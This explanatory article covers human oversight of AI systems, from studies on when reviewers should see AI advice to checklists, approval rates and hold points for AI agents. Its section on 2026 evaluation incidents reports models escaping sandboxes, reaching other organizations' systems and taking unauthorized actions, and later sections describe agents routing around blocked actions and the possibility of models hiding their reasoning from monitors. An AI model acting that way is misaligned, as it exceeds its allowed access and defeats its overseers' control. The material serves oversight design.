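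The judge-first group hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses and revised only about 5 percent of those that disagreed with the AI's. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, perhaps because the judge-first group spent so little time on the AI's answers.

The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. Of those the AI flagged, the AI-first group reported 67 percent and the judge-first group 65 percent. Experts may already examine critical items closely enough to resist anchoring, but Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

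Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed results from 199 online participants. Each looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had one of three designs meant to make them think first. Depending on the design, they recorded their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

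When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the three other designs combined. Those who saw it from the start picked the right ingredient in 8 percent of these cases, compared with 27 percent for the other designs and 49 percent for people who had no AI. Delaying a wrong suggestion therefore removed only part of the harm. Across all meals, the immediate and delayed designs scored almost the same, at 56 and 57 percent.

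The study found no significant difference among the three delayed designs, so it is weak evidence that recording a judgement itself helps. Simply waiting might work as well, or the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with non-experts. One found marginal gains from judging first, and the other, by some of the same researchers, found no anchoring and no difference in performance.

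### Teachers and doctors with language models

The clearest recent result in favour of judging first is in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge before seeing the AI's advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. GPT-4 drafted the advice, and Yan edited it so that half was sound and half contained a plausible error.

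When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times as high for people who judged the evidence before seeing the AI's answer as for those who saw the answer first. If 40 percent of the AI-first group had been right (an invented figure), about 56 percent of the judge-first group would have been. When the advice was sound, the judge-first group did slightly worse. That difference could have been due to chance, but it could also be substantial. If 80 percent of the AI-first group had been right, the confidence interval for the judge-first group would run from 71 to 82 percent.

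Half the advice in this experiment was wrong, which favours having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the AI's answer. With an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases, judging first would protect reviewers from wrong advice far less often.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* had physicians think aloud while diagnosing, and they also did best when they judged the case before seeing the AI's advice. When they judged first, they processed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them, unlike the radiologists who mostly ignored it.

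Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found a small difference in the other direction. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, and graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who judged first | 82% |
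| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two sequences was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the judge-first group 688. This difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six judge-first physicians who had not followed the instructions.

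The judge-first sequence in this trial had a flaw that other designers could easily repeat. Physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis shifted towards them. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found all three of the physician's diagnoses in the AI's analysis in 48 percent of the judge-first cases and 3 percent of the AI-first cases, even though the instructions told the AI to disregard the physician's answer. The judge-first group therefore received a less independent second opinion, which may explain some of its lower score. A system can avoid this by generating the AI's answer from the evidence alone and storing it until the reviewer has finished.

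In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 53 of 97 doctors diagnose difficult kidney cases themselves before seeing suggestions from GPT-5 that were fixed in advance. These 53 doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three answers 25 percent of the time before they saw the suggestions and 57 percent afterwards. GPT-5 alone reached 77 percent.

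The doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is weak evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice, because the trial's percentages imply that the 69 were all the initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right.

Every doctor in the AI group made a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so the trial cannot show whether doctors who saw the answer first would have accepted more of the correct suggestions. Those provisional judgements were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for doctors in the group without AI. The groups may have differed by chance, but people may also try less hard when they know an answer is coming.

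Reviewers can resist correct advice for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, both with the AI's answer shown first and with it shown after they had recorded their own diagnosis. Judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could reduce accuracy on difficult ones. *The Devil's Advocate* attributes the lower accuracy to professional identity, since an AI's answer challenges an expert's authority more openly when it contradicts a recorded diagnosis than when it is shown at the start.

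Leaving the timing to the reviewer does not clearly solve the problem. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it in about a quarter of the trials. They were no more accurate overall than when the answer was always shown, and slightly less accurate on the pairs the AI got right.

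### Checklists and gates for reviewers

Apart from the kidney trial, these experiments vary when the reviewer sees the AI's answer. None of them shows the best order for different checks, such as confirming a source, testing a calculation and looking for missing information. The evidence on item order from cockpits and control rooms may apply here, but these experiments do not test whether it does.

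*Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, from the newsletter behavioralengineer, suggests a judge-first sequence for code review checklists. The reviewer reads the proposed change, writes down a likely verdict or the main risk, opens the AI's recommendation, and then records what evidence changed either view. This is a practitioner's suggestion without measured results, but it is easy to try because a draft comment or a collapsed panel is enough to hide the recommendation.

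A checklist could also make the reviewer decide on each of the AI's suggestions separately. Many writing tools let people accept every suggestion at once, much as an operator ticks six boxes after returning to the panel. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) compares two groups of 65 students who had to accept or reject eight suggestions one at a time. One group also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Because both groups decided item by item, the comparison can measure the effect of writing a reason but not the effect of deciding on each suggestion separately.

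Larger jobs can have hold points, at which a person has to make a decision. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran an AI system through 280 complete social-science research projects. With no constraints, 72 percent of the runs had critical failures. With three hold points, and with ordinary software instead of the language model handling the data and statistics, 16 percent did. The drop reflects both changes together, but a further 80 runs with parts of the system removed suggested that each change helped independently.

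### A second AI that checks the first

The plant could have a second AI check the first one's reading of the photographs. An operator who sees their agreement before looking at the photographs may be even more inclined to accept their answer. The two AIs may also agree because they made the same error.

A second AI may have a slower effect on the operator's skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that a better automated checker can leave an organization worse at finding errors when the checker is unavailable. They start from a standard model of detection, in which the ability to tell faulty work from sound work is

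$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of errors that people catch, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work they wrongly reject, and $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up:

$$d'^2 = B + K + G.$$

Here $B$ is what people can detect without special training, $K$ is their trained skill, and $G$ is what the checker contributes. In Gan and Gan's example, $B$ is 0.25 and people wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work.

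For a team with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection from 21 to 37 percent without a checker, from 53 to 64 percent with a weak checker ($G$ = 2.25), and from 99.3 to 99.5 percent with a strong checker ($G$ = 16). Extra skill adds almost nothing when the strong checker is working, so an organization that minimizes its total costs will pay for less practice, even if it knows the checker will sometimes fail.

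| Checker | Skill kept | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, not from real teams. Averaged over working and interrupted periods, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker, so the strong checker may still be worth buying. During interruptions, however, the organization with the strong checker misses 41 percent, compared with 23 percent for the other.

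The argument assumes that skill fades without practice, that new training takes time, and that the organization knows when the checker has failed. It also assumes that people add information while the checker is working, because otherwise a better checker would not make their skill less valuable. The sources of evidence must be independent, which they are not if the reviewer and the checker share the same mistaken reference. The model leaves out automation bias, so real reviewers with a working checker could do worse than the table suggests. Some tools make expertise more valuable instead of replacing it, and the argument does not apply to them.

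The closest real evidence Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or doctors' effort could account for some of the fall.

Retraining people after a failure would come too late for the first decisions. Suppose skill fades by 10 percent a month and new training takes four months to have any effect. The team has to start about 37 percent above a required level to remain above it until the training takes effect. The organization could also delay decisions or tolerate more false alarms while the checker is down. In the simulation, wrongly rejecting 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raises the strong-checker team's detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

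Gan and Gan propose a trial that would introduce a checker to teams in random order, so that every team eventually gets it. The researchers would measure each team's unaided detection beforehand and record how much practice and training the team gets afterwards. From time to time they would remove the checker and test the team on cases with planted errors. They could also randomly assign some teams training to replace the lost practice. If unaided detection held steady despite less practice, the argument would be weak for that kind of work.

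The trial would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures $d'^2$ with a standard error of about 0.8, while the loss in the illustration is only 0.37 per period. Researchers would need to test many cases repeatedly or combine the results of many reviewers.

### When each sequence is preferable

The choice depends first on how often the AI is wrong. Let $w$ be that share of cases, $g$ the accuracy gained by judging first when the AI is wrong, and $l$ the accuracy lost when it is right. Judging first gives more correct decisions if

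$$w > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

In the X-ray table, $g$ is 4 points and $l$ is 2, so the AI would have to be wrong in more than a third of cases to pass the threshold. It was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. The meal experiment's results imply a gain of 19 points and a loss of about 5, which puts the threshold near one in five, though these figures cover all three delayed designs. Both thresholds are rough, and the first rests on differences small enough to be due to chance.

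The formula treats all mistakes as equal, but for a critical item some are worse than others. If the operator accepts an AI's false report that there is no bypass wire, the tank can overflow, whereas rejecting a correct report means an unnecessary walk to the tank. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, $g$ is multiplied by ten, and the X-ray figures give a threshold of about 5 percent.

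Showing the AI's answer first is preferable when the AI is clearly more accurate than the reviewer, its errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, and there are too many cases to analyse each one twice. This order also suits an AI that supplies evidence instead of a verdict, because withholding facts does not make a reviewer's judgement more independent in any useful sense. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams designing a product made better decisions when a chatbot gave them critical information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second.

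Judging the evidence before seeing the AI's answer is better when the reviewer can find errors that the AI misses, when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, or when the organization needs people who can work without the AI. Each provisional judgement gives reviewers some practice and creates a record of their unaided performance, if they take it seriously and later learn whether they were right. An organization that cannot do this for every case could do it for critical items and a random sample of the rest.

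Having the reviewer judge first also requires a rule for disagreements, since the radiologists kept nearly all their answers and the kidney doctors kept many wrong ones. At the detergent plant, the operator would record a judgement before seeing the AI's, and the AI would analyse the photographs without seeing the operator's answer. If the two disagreed, the operator would go to the tank and look for the wire instead of automatically accepting either answer.

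## Checks before, during and after an AI agent's run

An AI agent can use software tools to run commands, change files and send messages, unlike the AI that reads the detergent plant's photographs, which can mislead the operator but cannot control the tank. Suppose the plant has an agent merge duplicate batch records and delete the spare copies. The operator prepares the run, answers the agent's requests for permission and reviews the result. A missed check at any of these stages could cause the plant to lose records it needs.

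### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their AI models had gained access to other organizations' computers during tests. The tests measured how well the models could attack computer systems, so the models ran with reduced safeguards. In most of the tests, the models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

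According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open, so Anthropic's models did not have to break out to reach it. Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration being right, and it lists a process for verifying the isolation among the safeguards it needed. The models' instructions also said they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. Nobody had confirmed that access was blocked, so the statement was a written version of an empty check. Anthropic now has its partners phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

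*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got around OpenAI's controls in July and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents exploited weaknesses that nobody knew about.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Internet access left open by mistake | Unknown weaknesses in the isolation |
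| Check before the run | No established process for verifying the isolation | Sandbox tested and validated |
| Monitoring | For most evaluations, automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards | Monitors of the agents' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations |
| Checks added | Verification before every evaluation, explicit limits in the instructions, live monitoring that can end a run | Continuous testing of the isolation, compulsory monitoring, clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run |

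Requesting one outside web page from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the first fault in seconds. No routine check would have found the second, so OpenAI also needed monitoring during the run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors.

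Even a good isolation check does not help when an agent is supposed to have internet access. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately connected an Anthropic model to the live internet, where it took unauthorized actions. In that case, the useful checks were those on what the model could do once connected.

OpenAI also had several early warnings that it missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the evaluations.

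Both developers also learned to check the task itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that cannot finish a task by permitted means may look for other means. Anthropic therefore advises its partners to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution. Its own tests now include a misconfigured task with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it gets stuck.

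### A proposed pre-run checklist

The following list for the detergent plant's agent is a proposal that nobody has tested. The operator sets up the run first, then uses the list to verify it.

| Item | What the operator does and records | Reason for the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network | Requests an outside test page from the agent's environment and records the error | Critical and quick, and no interruption within the list can come before it |
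| 2. Permissions | Uses the agent's account to try to change a dummy file outside the records folder, and records the error | Critical, and done at the same screen as item 1 |
| 3. Stop control | Starts a dummy program that launches a second one, presses stop, and records when both ended | Critical, and must work before the agent first runs |
| 4. Log | Finds the tests from items 1 to 3 in the log and records the last entry's number | Has nothing to find until those tests have run |
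| 5. Alerts | Sends a test alert and records the code that the person on call reads back | May involve waiting for someone, so it follows the critical items |
| 6. Backup | Restores one batch record and records its date | Slow, and the permissions checked in item 2 limit which files the agent can damage |
| 7. Limits | Reads the agent's instructions and records which folder it may change | Easiest to compare with the permissions once item 2 is done |
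| 8. Task | Opens one pair of duplicates and records both numbers | Item 7 gives the folder to look in |
| 9. Hold point | Has the agent try to delete a dummy record, and records whether it waited for approval | The agent runs here for the first time, so the barriers come before it |
| 10. Start | Presses start. The launcher repeats items 1 and 2 and begins only if both pass | Settings may have changed since the first check |

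"Critical" is used more loosely here than for the tank, because an open network does no harm unless the agent also does something wrong. Items 1 to 3 count as critical because a fault in any of them could leave nothing to stop a harmful action.

Before an agent starts, a delay only loses time, whereas in a nuclear emergency it can be dangerous. The order of the checks therefore depends on interruptions, which checks rely on the results of earlier ones, and how soon a setting might change. Critical items go early in case the operator is interrupted, and item 10 repeats two of them because someone can change a software setting in seconds.

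Item 4 makes the three critical checks harder to skip unnoticed. An operator who missed the stop test would find no record of it in the log. The log has to be stored where the agent's account cannot write, or the agent could alter the evidence the operator relies on later.

The whole list might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for a run of several hours, but someone who starts forty short runs a day would soon stop using it. A script could do most of items 1 to 6 and keep the agent from starting if a check fails, so the operator would mainly have to read the limits and look at the task. The script could still mislead the operator, because a blocked test page shows only that one route to the internet is closed.

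Anthropic recommends a more thorough test of the isolation, in which the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This takes too long to repeat before every run, so the plant could have specialists do it whenever the environment changes. The launcher could then require a dated test result for the current version of the environment, as a refinery crew can check for a signed alarm test just before starting the feed.

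### How often people approve an agent's requests

During the run, an agent may ask for permission before it acts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. People may think more carefully about a plan, but they can also reject one because they prefer another approach, so the figures for plans and permission requests do not measure the same thing.

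Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic commissioned a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

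Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent. The overlap between the two shows how little the testers would have added to it:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, the testers caught 6, or about 5 percent. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for the testers to catch too, so the two checks were not independent.

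These figures are favorable to a product that Anthropic sells and was making the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The automated reviewer did slightly worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

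People let agents run without approvals more often as they gain experience. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarizing another Anthropic study, reports that new users did this about 20 percent of the time and users with 750 sessions more than 40 percent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that experienced users in that study also interrupted the agent more often. They may be replacing approval of each action with general monitoring, which could work as well if they watch closely.

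Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code does not make up for these approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they use agents more.

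An approval request can be worded so that the operator cannot check it properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users' review of the agent's actions had contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had turned approvals off, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Someone who approves a command to run a script has approved whatever the script contains. At the plant, a request that read "Delete 214 batch records, none of them in the backup" would let the operator judge the effect of the deletion before approving it.

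Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, copying customer names into a spreadsheet is harmless until the agent emails the spreadsheet to a supplier. An operator who sees only the request to send the file cannot tell that it contains customer names, so the request should also list the earlier steps that produced the file.

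### Evenly spaced requests and hold points

An agent could ask for a check at regular intervals, or only before irreversible actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants used both arrangements to supervise agents on multi-step tasks and repair the agents' mistakes. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

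Zhou and colleagues placed the checks to save time. A simplified version of the reasoning is as follows. Let a check take $c$ seconds and a step take $s$ seconds, and let $p$ be the chance of an error at each step. Checking every $k$ steps costs $c/k$ seconds per step. An error is on average about $k/2$ steps old when the operator finds it, so redoing the work costs about $psk/2$ seconds per step. The total is smallest when

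$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{ps}}.$$

If a check takes 30 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds and 3 percent of steps go wrong (all invented figures), the operator should check every ten steps.

The formula assumes that the operator can always redo the work. Suppose the agent permanently deletes the spare records at step 28. The operator last checked after step 20, so nobody has checked steps 21 to 27 or the deletion itself. The chance of at least one error in those eight steps is $1-0.97^8$, or about 22 percent. A hold point before step 28 would let the operator review the seven earlier steps and the planned deletion before the records are lost. But with that hold point alone, an error at step 1 could waste 27 steps of work. It makes sense to use regular checks to save time and hold points to prevent harm, though no published study appears to have compared the two.

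Design advice for agents generally favours hold points. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope, while low-risk steps may need only a log and a later check. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions similarly. The agent may read files freely and edit those in the project folder, where the user can review the changes, but most other actions go to an automated reviewer rather than a person.

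Giving people fewer requests is meant to make them look harder at each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | Average number of requests | Share of out-of-scope requests approved |
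|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model for routine actions, the person for the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The person, using rules set in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 67% |

The second arrangement is the closest to hold points. The model referred ten actions to participants, including all seven that were out of scope, but they were no stricter with these actions than the group that decided on every action. In the third arrangement, participants mostly set their rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope requests they saw. The comparison with this third group is less reliable because Yan added participants to it later without random assignment.

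The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so they provide little evidence about fatigue after hundreds of requests. They suggest that people approve bad requests for reasons other than fatigue, probably including that many of the actions sounded helpful. In the group that decided everything, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet. The same number let it buy $12 of travel insurance, so the word "permanently" did not obviously make them more careful.

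A hold point therefore needs a question that the operator cannot answer by habit. Before seeing the agent's request, the operator at the plant could count the duplicates in one month's records and write down how many should be deleted. If the operator wrote down 20 and the agent proposed to delete 60 records from that month, the difference would be hard to overlook.

### What a check after the run can still prevent

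A check after the run can prevent harm only if the agent's work has not yet taken effect, or if someone can still undo or limit it:

| What the agent did | What a later check can achieve |
|---|---|
| Changed a copy of the records | Prevent all harm to the originals, if the operator checks before replacing them |
| Changed the originals, with a backup | Undo the change, but not any decisions made from the wrong records |
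| Exposed a password | Limit the harm, if someone changes the password before anyone misuses it |
| Emailed a customer list to a supplier | Prevent only a repetition |

The plant can move work into the first row by changing how the agent does it. The agent could merge the duplicates in a copy and leave its emails as drafts, so that the final review becomes a hold point. Software teams do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to accept them.

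Reviewers then have to keep examining the agent's work closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in each person's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

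The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but they think the cause was longer queues rather than slower reading.

Some actions leave no trace in the finished work, so the operator has to read the log to find them. Comparing the records with the backup would show which ones were missing, but not whether the agent had read the payroll files during the run. The agent's own summary is poor evidence, because an agent that misunderstood its limits may honestly report that it kept to them.

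Reading logs late delays the discovery of incidents. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the earliest of the company's incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

Reading only a sample also delays discovery. If plant staff read one log in ten at random, they have a 10 percent chance of seeing any particular bad run. A recurring fault has to occur 22 times before the chance of finding it reaches 90 percent. Sampling suits gradual problems, such as an agent that deletes slightly more than it should. If a single run could do serious harm, staff should read the whole log the same day or have a monitor read it as the agent works.

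### Oversight checklists for organizations

Some checklists for human oversight are meant for institutions rather than operators. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. The institutions can use it to assess how mature their own oversight is. The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance, and it covers automated decisions about people, not agents in general.

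Several of the EDPS's items match the earlier evidence from plants and cockpits. Operators should have the authority to halt the whole system without reprisal, a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks while overseeing the system. The organization should record every override, test how operators decide without the system, and insert anomalies to see whether they notice. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use.

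The items on the EDPS list are grouped by topics such as training, authority and auditing, rather than by the order of work. An operator about to start an agent cannot create a workload limit or arrange an independent audit. An organization could also complete every item and still start an agent with internet access open. Managers could go through the list every few months and turn some of the answers into operator items. For example, "Operators can halt the system" becomes the stop test in item 3 of the proposed list.

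*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs into three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone halts or corrects a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people study many outputs and change the system, the task or the organization. In compliance oversight, someone enforces rules and contracts. Pre-run checks, hold points and the stop control support real-time oversight, while most of the EDPS items belong to the other two kinds. The framework draws on research in several fields, but it, too, is an untested proposal.

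Part of the reason for this work is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Many agents, probably including one that tidies up batch records, will not count as high-risk, so their operators will need other reasons to do the checks.

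### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

Each of the ten items on the detergent plant's original list has a right and a wrong state, which gives 1,024 combinations. An agent with 20 tools that takes 30 steps can use them in about $10^{39}$ orders, before counting what it does with each tool. A designer can list the ways a valve may be wrong, but not everything an agent might do. The agent's surroundings are much more like a plant, because the network is either open or closed, the account either can or cannot delete files, and the operator can test both. The evidence from plants and cockpits therefore applies better to checks before the run than to checks during it.

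A permission is also a weaker barrier than a closed valve, because an agent may look for another way to do what was blocked, while nothing at the detergent plant responds to a failed check by finding another way to fill the tank. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than the task required while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. One practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. To account for this, Claude Code's automatic mode stops the agent and brings in the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

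An operator supervising an agent sees mostly text that the agent or its tools produce. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the computer carries out. Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can help, but Anthropic tries to avoid training models on that reasoning because doing so might teach them to hide their reasoning. This risk does not arise with a plant's gauges, which can be faulty but do not learn from being checked.

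Speed makes human intervention harder still. At Texas City, the crew had about three hours to notice the rising liquid. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because staff stop the activity when they are unsure. But an agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions in those 30 minutes. For irreversible actions, the computer has to stop the agent first and then let the operator decide whether it may continue.
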